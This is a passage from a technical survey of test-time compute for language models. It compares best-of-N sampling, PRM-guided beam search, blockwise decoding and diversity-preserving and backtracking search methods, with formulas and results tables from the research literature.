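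This suggests choosing the method by difficulty. Snell and colleagues picked the best method for each difficulty level on half of the problems and tested the choice on the other half. At small budgets, this nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generations instead of 64. A real user doesn't know how often the model will succeed, so the researchers also sorted the problems by the PRM's average score. That worked about as well at small budgets, but some of the benefit disappeared at large ones.

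The fourfold saving in compute excludes the compute used to measure difficulty. Both ways of sorting problems used 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. A developer therefore saves compute only by estimating difficulty from far fewer samples, or from samples the search needs anyway.

### Results with newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and PRMs from several developers. They replaced the five equal groups with fixed thresholds because dividing the problems into fifths would have put many easy ones in the "hard" groups for the largest Qwen model, which solved 76% of the MATH problems in more than 80% of its attempts.

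The best method depended on the generator's size. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. Between 7 and 32 billion, beam search was still better on hard problems, while a variant that runs several smaller searches in parallel did well on the rest. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-N performed best at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues explain that large models make fewer mistakes in intermediate steps, so they have less need for a verifier to choose each one.

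The choice of PRM mattered at least as much. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, search improved steadily with the budget when guided by PRMs from the Skywork or Qwen families. With Math-Shepherd and another PRM, both trained on a different model's solutions, search did worse than a majority vote. Errors in scoring an unfamiliar generator's solutions do more damage in search than in best-of-N, because search uses the scores to choose which partial solutions to extend, while best-of-N uses them only to rank finished solutions.

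A good PRM can compensate for a much smaller generator. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the following accuracies for Qwen2.5 models.

| Benchmark | 3B, one answer | 3B, search with K = 8 | 32B, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 |

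In their experiments, the small model does this with help from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. A smaller PRM can also work if it reasons before it scores. Khalifa and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM to guide a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 MATH problems. ThinkPRM beat a conventional PRM built on the same base model by about 5 points. At 16 candidates per round, it also beat the best ready-made PRM they tried by more than 7 points.

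Search also makes users wait longer than the amount of generated text would suggest. Steps vary in length, and the search can't choose among the candidates until the slowest one has finished its step. Jeong and colleagues found that this waiting was a median of 20% to 55% of the running time, and more on harder problems. A system can let fast candidates continue before the scores arrive, but then it generates many steps that it later discards. When a server handled more than eight requests at once, this method generated text more slowly than waiting did, so the researchers developed ways to drop hopeless candidates early and score the others in batches.

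### Selecting blocks of text

Essays and chat answers have no natural reasoning steps, but a search can split them into blocks of equal length. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, draw K continuations of M tokens each, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat until the answer ends. This is beam search with b = 1. If M covers the whole answer, the method is the same as best-of-K.

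The score comes from a prefix scorer, a model that estimates the average reward of the finished answer if the language model continues unaided. This is the value from the earlier discussion, with any reward in place of correctness. Mudgal and colleagues also use it for single tokens. In that version, called tokenwise control, the system draws the next token $z$ with a probability proportional to

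$$\pi(z\mid x,y)\,e^{\lambda V(x,y,z)},$$

where $y$ is the text so far. This is the tilted policy of reinforcement learning, applied one token at a time. The prefix scorer has to evaluate every possible next token, whereas in the blockwise method it runs only once per candidate block.

Blockwise selection needs far fewer candidates than best-of-N because it selects many times per answer. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

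$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{M}\right\rceil\left(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right),$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. An answer of 256 tokens in blocks of 32 goes through eight selections. With K = 4, the limit is 5.1 nats, and best-of-N needs about 440 candidates to reach the same figure. This strength is also a danger, since many small selections add up to a strong push toward high scores. It helps to explain why Snell and colleagues' beam search overoptimized on easy problems at budgets that were still safe for best-of-N.

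In the experiments, blockwise selection was most successful when the reward was the answer's length, which a scorer can measure exactly once the answer is complete. With this reward, six candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Beirami and colleagues write that the method generally achieves the same trade-off with a tenth as many candidates.

Blockwise selection did less well with learned rewards. On helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries, it clearly beat reinforcement learning methods such as IPO but didn't match best-of-N at the same divergence, probably because the prefix scorer was less accurate than the reward model used to train it. On pairs of finished answers, the scorer's ratings matched people's choices 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Shorter blocks generally made the trade-off worse, and Mudgal and colleagues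 tested none longer than 32 tokens.

Blockwise search does better when methods are compared on reward alone, without regard to divergence. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) scored each answer on several goals and looked at its lowest score. Sampling four candidates per 16-token block achieved a higher worst-case reward than sampling 16 complete answers of 256 tokens.

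In chat, a system that works in blocks can show the user each block as soon as it chooses it, whereas best-of-N can't show anything until all N answers are complete. The prefix scorer kept working without retraining when Mudgal and colleagues replaced the language model with a larger one.

### Why search can win on long solutions

Suppose a solution has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins it. A full solution is then right with probability $p^L$, which shrinks exponentially as the solution gets longer. Best-of-N has to draw whole solutions until one happens to be right throughout. A search with a perfect step scorer only needs one right step among the K in each round, so it succeeds with probability

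$$\big(1-(1-p)^K\big)^L.$$

The table shows what each method needs for a 95% chance of success when $p = 0.8$ and the search keeps one step per round.

| Steps in the solution | Chance that one full solution is right | Solutions needed for best-of-N | Steps written by best-of-N | Candidates per round for search | Steps written by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 27 | 270 | 4 | 40 |
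| 20 | 1.2% | 259 | 5,180 | 4 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 210,000 | 10.5 million | 5 | 250 |

Real scorers make mistakes, and these compound too. If the scorer picks a right step 98% of the time when one is available, the 50-step search succeeds only 36% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Keeping b partial solutions instead of one reduces this problem, because the right path only has to stay among the top b. But search replaces one difficult judgment at the end with dozens, each of which has to be very reliable.

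He and colleagues prove a formal version of the argument. In their analysis a step is a single token, and the search ranks partial answers by likelihood, as in classical beam search. A reward model scores only the b finished answers. For a best answer of L tokens, they define two coverage coefficients:

- $C_{\max}$ is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the model gives to any of the answer's tokens.
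- $\bar C$ is 1 divided by the probability of the whole answer.

If every token has a probability of 0.8, $C_{\max}$ is 1.25 at any length, but $\bar C$ is about 70,000 for 50 tokens. Known guarantees for best-of-N require a number of samples that grows with $\bar C$.

Their algorithm, confidence-filtered beam search, draws $n$ next tokens from each kept partial answer and estimates their probabilities by counting. It discards tokens that turn up too rarely, then keeps the b likeliest partial answers. The filter matters because plain beam search can need many more samples. If $n$ is large enough, the expected loss of true reward is at most

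$$L\,e^{-n/(2C_{\max}L^2)}+\frac{2C_{\max}}{b}\,e^{-\kappa^2 n/(48C_{\max})}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\sqrt{\bar C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term bounds the chance that the filter removes a token of the best answer, and the second bounds the chance that the best answer falls out of the top $b$. Both shrink quickly as $n$ grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of draws needed to make them small grows as $bL^3C_{\max}$, which is polynomial in the length.

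The last two terms come from the reward model's errors, where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is its error on the best answer and $\varepsilon^2$ is its mean squared error over the language model's answers. Drawing more answers doesn't reduce either term, and the last term still depends on $\bar C$. For $\bar C = 70{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is 5.3, so the bound guarantees nothing, because rewards run from 0 to 1. He and colleagues show that their method can't avoid this dependence on $\bar C$ in the worst case.

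The constant $\kappa$ comes from the theorem's strongest assumption, which is that at every length, the beginning of the best answer has an average log-probability per token at least $\kappa$ higher than that of any other text of that length. This includes texts that differ from that beginning only in the last token, so the best answer's next token must always be the most likely one. A model running at temperature 0 would then write the best answer without any search. The theorem isn't trivial, because He and colleagues assume that the algorithm can draw samples but can't see the probabilities. They also prove that without the assumption about $\kappa$, a likelihood-based search with b = 1 can lose the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

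The theorem therefore doesn't cover the problems for which people most want search, where the model rarely writes the right solution. Search guided by a verifier's scores might still find that solution, but no comparable guarantee exists. The main experiments by He and colleagues fit the theory but use a simulated language model. With a success rate of 0.8 per step, the accuracy of best-of-N and of the voting methods fell quickly as solutions got longer, while that of beam search did not.

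### Models that reason at length

Snell and colleagues' model wrote short solutions with recognizable steps. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens in one pass, trying several approaches and correcting themselves, so a single answer contains much of the search. The correctness of a step is a poor score for such text because a wrong step may be harmless if the model corrects it later. It is also hard to decide where a step ends.

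Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted the search to use blocks of 4,096 tokens and scores from a value model. To create training data, they cut reasoning texts off at random points, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish them, and labeled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished. They trained a value model of the same size on 2.5 million completions, and it can score a text at any token. Because it runs only once per block, it adds far less than 1% to the computation.

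The test used 120 problems from four high school competitions, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a budget of 256 generations. For each scorer, the table compares the search with a weighted vote over 256 complete solutions. The search also ended with a weighted vote, which worked much better than returning the single solution with the highest score. A plain majority vote got 39.7%.

| Scorer | Weighted vote | Search |
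|---|---|---|
| Value model | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Reward model trained on the same data | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Searching with the value model solved three more problems than voting with it. With the two existing PRMs, both larger, searching added less than half a percentage point. When the same value model guided bigger generators, search beat a plain majority vote by 56.4% to 50.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only by 61.0% to 59.6% with a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four exams, the larger model did better with the majority vote, by 67.0% to 59.6%.

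*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once beam search used more than two beams. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy leveled off or declined. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) argues that the effect of a wider beam depends on the scores' signal-to-noise ratio, so a failure with one scorer doesn't rule out success with another.

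For a strong reasoning model, it therefore makes sense to start by sampling complete answers and choosing among them with a vote or a verifier. This is simpler than step-level search, and all the candidates can be generated in parallel. The evidence for step-level search is strongest for small models working on problems they can sometimes solve, with a PRM trained on solutions like theirs.

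## How beam search discards good solutions and loses diversity

In best-of-N, if the reward model scores one answer too low, this doesn't affect the other answers. Step-level beam search drops partial solutions at every step and never returns to them, so a score that is too low can eliminate every continuation of a good partial solution. Several of the solutions it keeps may also share the same beginning, and a mistake there can make them all wrong.

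### How the survivors come to share a beginning

Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat three people in a row of seven chairs with no two side by side. The search scores six candidates per round and keeps two. In the first round it kept plans P and Q. Plan P sets out the four empty chairs and puts the people in three of the five gaps around them. Plan Q counts all possible seatings and subtracts those with people side by side. The table shows the second round, with invented scores.

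| Plan | Next step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P | There are 10 ways to choose three of the five gaps | 0.79 |
| P | There are 10 ways to choose the gaps, so the answer is 10 | 0.15 |
| P | There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to choose the gaps | 0.08 |
| Q | There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 seatings in all | 0.84 |
| Q | There are 210 seatings in all, and three pairs of people who could be neighbors | 0.80 |
| Q | There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 seatings in all | 0.10 |

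The search keeps two continuations of plan Q and drops plan P, which needed only one more line to multiply 10 sets of chairs by 6 orders and get the right answer, 60. Plan Q also leads to 60, but it is easier to get wrong. Each of the three pairs sits side by side in 60 seatings, which makes 180, but this total double-counts the 30 seatings in which all three people sit in a row. A model that overlooks the double counting subtracts 180 instead of 150 from the 210 possible seatings and answers 30. If the model usually makes this mistake, all the remaining solutions will probably end in 30.

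The solutions that beam search keeps would come to share a beginning even if their scores were random. Suppose a search randomly keeps 4 of 16 candidates in each round and generates four continuations of each. After 7.3 more rounds on average, all four solutions start with the same first step. Real scores probably speed this up, because a beginning that the scorer overrates tends to raise the scores of all its continuations. Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *Scaling test-time compute* describes search trees that collapsed onto one path after a single step got a high score.

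Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) measured the loss of diversity in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in tokens at any position instead of from left to right. For each GSM8K problem, they ran eight answers halfway, kept the one with the highest PRM score, made eight copies of it and finished each copy separately. The finished pools contained 1.75 different answers on average, compared with 4.31 for eight independent attempts, and coverage was 67.30% instead of 81.05%. Even a perfect scorer could therefore get no more than 67.30% from the guided pools. With the same computation, an ordinary outcome reward model got 75.13% by choosing among independent answers.

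Keeping more candidates lowers the risk of discarding every path to a right answer. In the middle of generation, this happened 37% of the time when only the top candidate was kept, 23% with two, and 10% with four. Early cuts were the riskiest because the PRM could hardly judge an answer that was still mostly masked. Its chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 54% at that stage, where guessing gives 50%, and rose to 77% near the end. In left-to-right generation, the PRM scores a complete beginning instead of scattered words, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary search.

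### Search compared with independent attempts

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether an ordinary step-level search still finds more right answers than independent sampling as both get larger. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. The scorer was either a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data or an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which estimates a partial solution's chance of success but learns only from whether final answers are correct.

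One experiment compared the coverage of b finished solutions from a beam search with that of b independent attempts. The search tried eight next steps for each path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as independent sampling, which should have given it a large advantage.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but it had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, OVM-guided search lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The next table gives the search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left problems of that level out of the training data.

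| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

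The deficits are largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, the ones people most want search to solve. The PRM's poor results may be partly due to missing labels and other noise in its training data. Yu and colleagues didn't test larger scorers, which might have kept search ahead for longer.

To find the cause, they examined failed searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could complete it correctly in at least one of 4 attempts for GSM8K or 16 for MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, there was a round in which the generator had produced valid candidates and the OVM kept none of them. In the remaining 11% to 23%, the generator had produced no valid candidate at some step. Because one success in 16 attempts was enough for a candidate to count as valid, some of the rejected candidates had only a small chance of success.

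Sampling more candidates didn't stop the scorer from discarding valid ones. As Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the scorer kept a valid one for only slightly more problems, and sometimes for fewer. The harmful selections were most common when few candidates were valid.

These comparisons all measure coverage, but a user who gets a single answer cares about accuracy. A pool with lower coverage can still give better answers if more of its solutions are right. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, guided search with eight candidates chose the right answer for 65.18% of the problems, while a majority vote over eight independent answers did so for 60.05%, even though the independent answers had higher coverage. For tasks with a proof checker or complete tests, coverage and accuracy are practically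 the same, so lower coverage means fewer solved problems.

### How the best wrong candidate overtakes the right one

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues calculate how many candidates a noisy scorer can handle in one selection. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is right, and its quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$. Every score includes independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

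The right candidate gets one draw of noise, which averages zero. The best of the $n-1$ wrong candidates has the highest noise of $n-1$ draws, which raises its expected score by approximately

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

The right candidate's expected score is higher only if $\Delta$ exceeds this amount. Solving for $n$ gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool size:

$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

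The table adds the chance that the right candidate has the highest score in a pool of that size.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | $\hat n$ | Chance that the right candidate scores highest | Chance of picking it at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | about 8 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | about 91 | 69% | 1% |

Tripling the ratio of the quality gap to the noise raises the useful pool size from 3 to 91, so improving the scorer does far more than widening the search. The last two columns show that at $\hat n$ the scorer still finds the right candidate about two thirds of the time, far more often than a random choice would, so selection is not yet doing harm at that size. One reason is that the square-root formula overstates the bonus. It gives 3 standard deviations for the highest of 90 normal draws, but the average is about 2.5. The model is also pessimistic because a real pool may contain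 several right candidates, and because a search that keeps b candidates loses the right one only if at least b wrong ones outscore it.

Dalal and colleagues tested the theory on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including math, medicine and logic. Their search kept b partial solutions and generated b continuations of each. They scored the candidates either by perplexity, with less surprising text scoring higher, or with the Math-Shepherd PRM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

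| Generator | Perplexity, b = 1 | Perplexity, b = 4 | PRM, b = 1 | PRM, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With b = 1, each step has only one candidate, so the scorer has no effect. Widening the search improved results for every generator when the PRM scored the candidates, but for none noticeably when perplexity did. The drops for Llama and Mistral under perplexity are uncertain, since the standard errors at b = 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points. If the drops are real, independent noise in the scores probably doesn't explain them, because it can't make selection worse than a random choice. Perplexity would have to systematically favor certain wrong answers, such as fluent but careless ones.

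The experiment didn't locate a maximum useful width for the PRM, because accuracy was highest at b = 4, the widest search tested. Running one subject with one random seed at that width took about a week on a single GPU. Developers also can't calculate $\hat n$ directly, because they can't directly observe the gap or the noise.

Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing b = 2 with b = 1 on a small set of problems before trying anything wider, and checking the margin between the two highest scores. On biology questions scored by perplexity, the margin was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one of these selections, the search selected a path to the wrong answer by a margin of 0.009. Checking the margin is most useful when the top two candidates really differ, because a small margin between two rewordings of the same step is harmless.

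### Rare steps that look common

A search that ranks paths by the model's own probabilities can also discard the right path when its estimates of those probabilities are wrong. If the search can only sample from the model, it has to estimate a token's probability from how often the token appears, which overstates the probability of any rare token that happens to be sampled. He and colleagues constructed a case in which these errors make plain beam search fail.

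Suppose each correct token has probability $1/C$, with $C=50$, and the search samples 150 next tokens from each partial answer. The correct first token appears about three times, so its estimated probability is about 0.02. The other first tokens come from an enormous vocabulary, so each appears at most once and has an estimated probability of at most 1/150, or about 0.007. The correct token therefore ranks first after the first step.

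After the right first token, the right second token again has a probability of 0.02, so the right path's estimated probability is 0.0004. After any wrong first token, the model has only two continuations, each with a probability of one half. Each wrong path therefore gets an estimate of about 0.0033, eight times as high, although its true probability is far lower than the right path's. There are more than enough wrong paths to fill the beam, so beam search discards the right one.

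He et al. prove that in such cases, a search that draws at most $C^2/16$ tokens from each partial answer loses the correct partial answer at least half the time, even if it keeps up to half as many partial answers as it draws tokens. Their proof assumes a vocabulary much larger than $C^4$, which is 6.25 million for $C=50$. Language models have far fewer tokens, but there are easily that many possible reasoning steps.

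To fix this, they discard any next token whose estimated probability is below a threshold slightly under $1/C$. In the example, this removes a token that appears once in 150 draws but usually keeps the right token, given enough draws. Under the assumptions described in the previous section, the number of draws needed then grows roughly in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$. Since $C$ is unknown in practice, they instead discard tokens that appear less than 0.3 times as often as the most common one. This filter can also remove a right step if the model rarely writes it. The scaling result applies to search by likelihood, so it doesn't show how many samples a search guided by a PRM needs.

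### Outputs that score well and say little

Snell and colleagues found two kinds of degenerate solutions in their PRM-guided searches. Some ended with repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others had only one or two steps. Both patterns can prevent a low score, since restating earlier work adds no new mistakes and a very short solution has few steps that could be wrong.

Machine translation researchers had encountered a similar problem years earlier with beam search that ranks by probability alone. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), one English-German system translated best when it kept 10 partial translations. With wider beams, the search found translations with higher probability, but they were too short.

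Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, eliminated search errors with a method that always finds the most probable translation. For more than half of the sentences in a standard test set, that translation was empty. The system was usable because ordinary beam search usually failed to find the most probable translation, even when it kept 100 partial translations.

An empty translation can be more probable than any good one. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%. If the model also gives a probability of 0.1% to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Sampling from the model would still almost always produce something sensible, because the probabilities of the many good translations add up, even though each is less probable than the empty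 one. By requiring a minimum length, Stahlberg and Byrne traced the problem to a general bias toward short translations.

Stronger search doesn't hurt in every task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce the right form of a word, such as a past tense. The empty output was almost never the most probable one, and choosing the most likely symbol at each step often found the most probable output without a wider search. These outputs are short and usually have one right form, so the probability isn't spread over many good answers. Whether stronger search helps therefore depends on how good the highest-scoring output is, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

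### Keeping the survivors different

A direct remedy is to penalize similarity. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) addresses the problem that most completed sequences stem from one highly rated beginning and differ only slightly. It divides the beam into groups that choose their next tokens one after another. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it, group $g$ gives a possible next token $z$ the score

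$$\log \pi(z\mid y) - \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{g-1} O_j(z).$$

Here $y$ is the group's text so far, $O_j(z)$ is larger the more $z$ repeats what group $j$ has already chosen, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20. The first group takes the more likely one. With $\lambda=0.6$, that token's score for the second group falls to −1.29, below −1.20, so that group takes the other token.

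A penalty on shared tokens can miss two sequences that mean the same thing but use different words. *SPADE* (2026), a method for generating local search queries such as "hot pot nearby", raises this objection and instead gives lower-ranked sequences a bonus so that more of them survive. It also argues that diverse beam search can make the best sequence worse, although the formula above does not penalize the first group. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) chooses all the surviving sequences together, using a matrix of the similarities between candidates. In machine translation, it produced more varied sets than ordinary beam search with little loss of quality.

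When beam search is used on reasoning steps, a wider beam gives little protection against the scorer's mistakes if the candidates are near-copies, because one mistake can raise all their scores. The candidates that survive should differ in ways that make the scorer less likely to misjudge them together. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan treat the PRM's scores as uncertain and keep a set of partial solutions that balances high scores with diversity. Their method improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining.

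Hugging Face's remedy, Diverse Verifier Tree Search, keeps the beginnings apart by force. For a budget of N candidates and M continuations per step, it works as follows:

1. Start N/M separate trees.
2. In each tree, keep the step with the highest PRM score.
3. Write M continuations of that step and keep the best one.
4. Repeat step 3 until each tree has a finished solution.

Candidates are compared only with others in the same tree, so an overrated step can't displace the paths in other trees. Each tree is fragile because it keeps only one path, but using many trees compensates for this. If each tree has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer and the trees fail independently, at least one of 16 trees will reach it 97% of the time. The benefit is much smaller if the scorer gives the highest score to the same wrong approach in every tree.

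Hugging Face compared the methods on MATH-500 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and budgets of up to 256. On average, ordinary beam search matched best-of-16 with a budget of 4, and best-of-256 with a budget of 16. But at large budgets it did worse than best-of-N on easy problems, and sometimes worse than a majority vote. Diverse Verifier Tree Search did better than ordinary beam search at large budgets, especially on easy and medium problems, but worse at small budgets. With a budget of 8 and four continuations per step, there are only two trees, so each has only four continuations to choose from and separating them adds little diversity.

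### Sampling the survivors instead of ranking them

A search can also give every candidate some chance of survival. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) adapts particle filtering, a statistical method that repeatedly resamples a population of guesses. The search gives each partial solution a weight based on its PRM score, then draws the next population at random in proportion to those weights. In the seating example, ranking always eliminates plan P. If the search instead draws two survivors at random in proportion to their scores, allowing repeats, the good continuation of plan P survives 49% of the time.

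Yu and colleagues tested random selection on the rounds of their OVM-guided searches, drawing survivors by the soft best-of-N rule with a temperature $T$. At $T=1$, the share of rounds in which at least one valid candidate survived was higher than under ranking by 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.4 on MATH, and 11.8 and 10.3 on the two unfamiliar sets. At $T=10$, selection is almost random, since a score of 1 makes a candidate only about 11% more likely to be drawn than a score of 0, but it still did better than ranking on all four sets.

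That result shows how misleading the OVM's top ranks were, but it doesn't mean random selection gives better final answers. It measures whether at least one valid candidate survives, which favors spreading the choice widely, and a search that always chose at random would gain nothing from its scorer.

Random draws also don't guarantee diversity, because copies of one partial solution with a very high weight can fill most of the next population. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that particle filtering converges too early when the PRM is imperfect. It modifies the method to preserve diversity during the search and to look ahead at where each path leads. The modified method outperformed standard particle filtering at every population size tested.

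A diverse pool of answers helps little if the final choice is poor. When Zhan and colleagues replaced ranking with resampling in their diffusion model, coverage recovered from 67.30% to 77.89%, and the average number of different answers rose from 1.75 to 3.95. But accuracy rose only from 65.18% to 65.48%, because the same PRM also picked the final answer. On a fixed pool of independent answers, a PRM retrained only on finished solutions was right 75.40% of the time, compared with 42.84% for the original PRM. Using one scorer to guide the search and another to choose the final answer may therefore be worthwhile.

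### Going back to an earlier step

Each of these methods still discards partial solutions for good. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose an algorithm called VGB that can return to an earlier point. It treats all possible partial answers as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From a partial answer $s$, the walk moves to a continuation $s'$ or back to the previous step with probabilities proportional to

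$$\pi(s'\mid s)\,V(s') \quad\text{and}\quad V(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next step and $V$ is the estimated value.

Suppose two equally likely next steps have values of 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2. If the current step's value is also 0.2, as it should be, the walk goes back half the time. If the scorer overrates the current step at 0.4, the walk goes back two thirds of the time. Overrating a step therefore makes the walk more likely to go back from it, whereas beam search gives an overrated step more continuations.

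Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors in the intermediate values then don't accumulate as answers get longer, provided each estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and the algorithm has access to the exact reward of finished answers. The guarantee is for sampling from a distribution that favors high-reward answers, like the tilted policy, rather than for finding the single best answer. The number of moves the analyzed version needs grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length. A simple change reduces this to the square, which is still a lot of computation for long answers.

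They also give an example in which beam search fails even with perfectly accurate values. An answer is a string of 20 binary digits, and the language model picks each digit by a fair coin toss. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value after a first digit of 1 is therefore 1/512, while the value after a first digit of 0 is only 1/1,024, because the model without guidance ends with ten zeros once in 1,024 attempts on average.

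Beam search ranks a first digit of 1 above 0 because its value is twice as high. After ten digits, 512 partial answers start with 1, enough to fill any beam up to that width, so the search has dropped every answer that starts with 0. It returns an answer with a reward of 1/512. A method that samples answers in proportion to their reward finds one with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

The value accurately measures what the language model would achieve by itself, but it doesn't account for the search guiding the model's later choices. If the search had kept the 0, exact values would have easily guided it to ten zeros. Choosing by value still beats unaided sampling here, with a reward of 0.0020 instead of 0.0015, but it misses nearly all of the available reward. On other problems, however, beam search gets a higher reward than sampling does.

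The experiments with VGB used small models and simple tasks. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reproduced the correct mix of test-case lengths more closely than a method that applies the same values but never backtracks, with an error of 70 instead of 92. It had no clear advantage in the mix of data types. The gains mostly required extra computation, and Rohatgi and colleagues didn't test whether backtracking solves more math problems than beam search.
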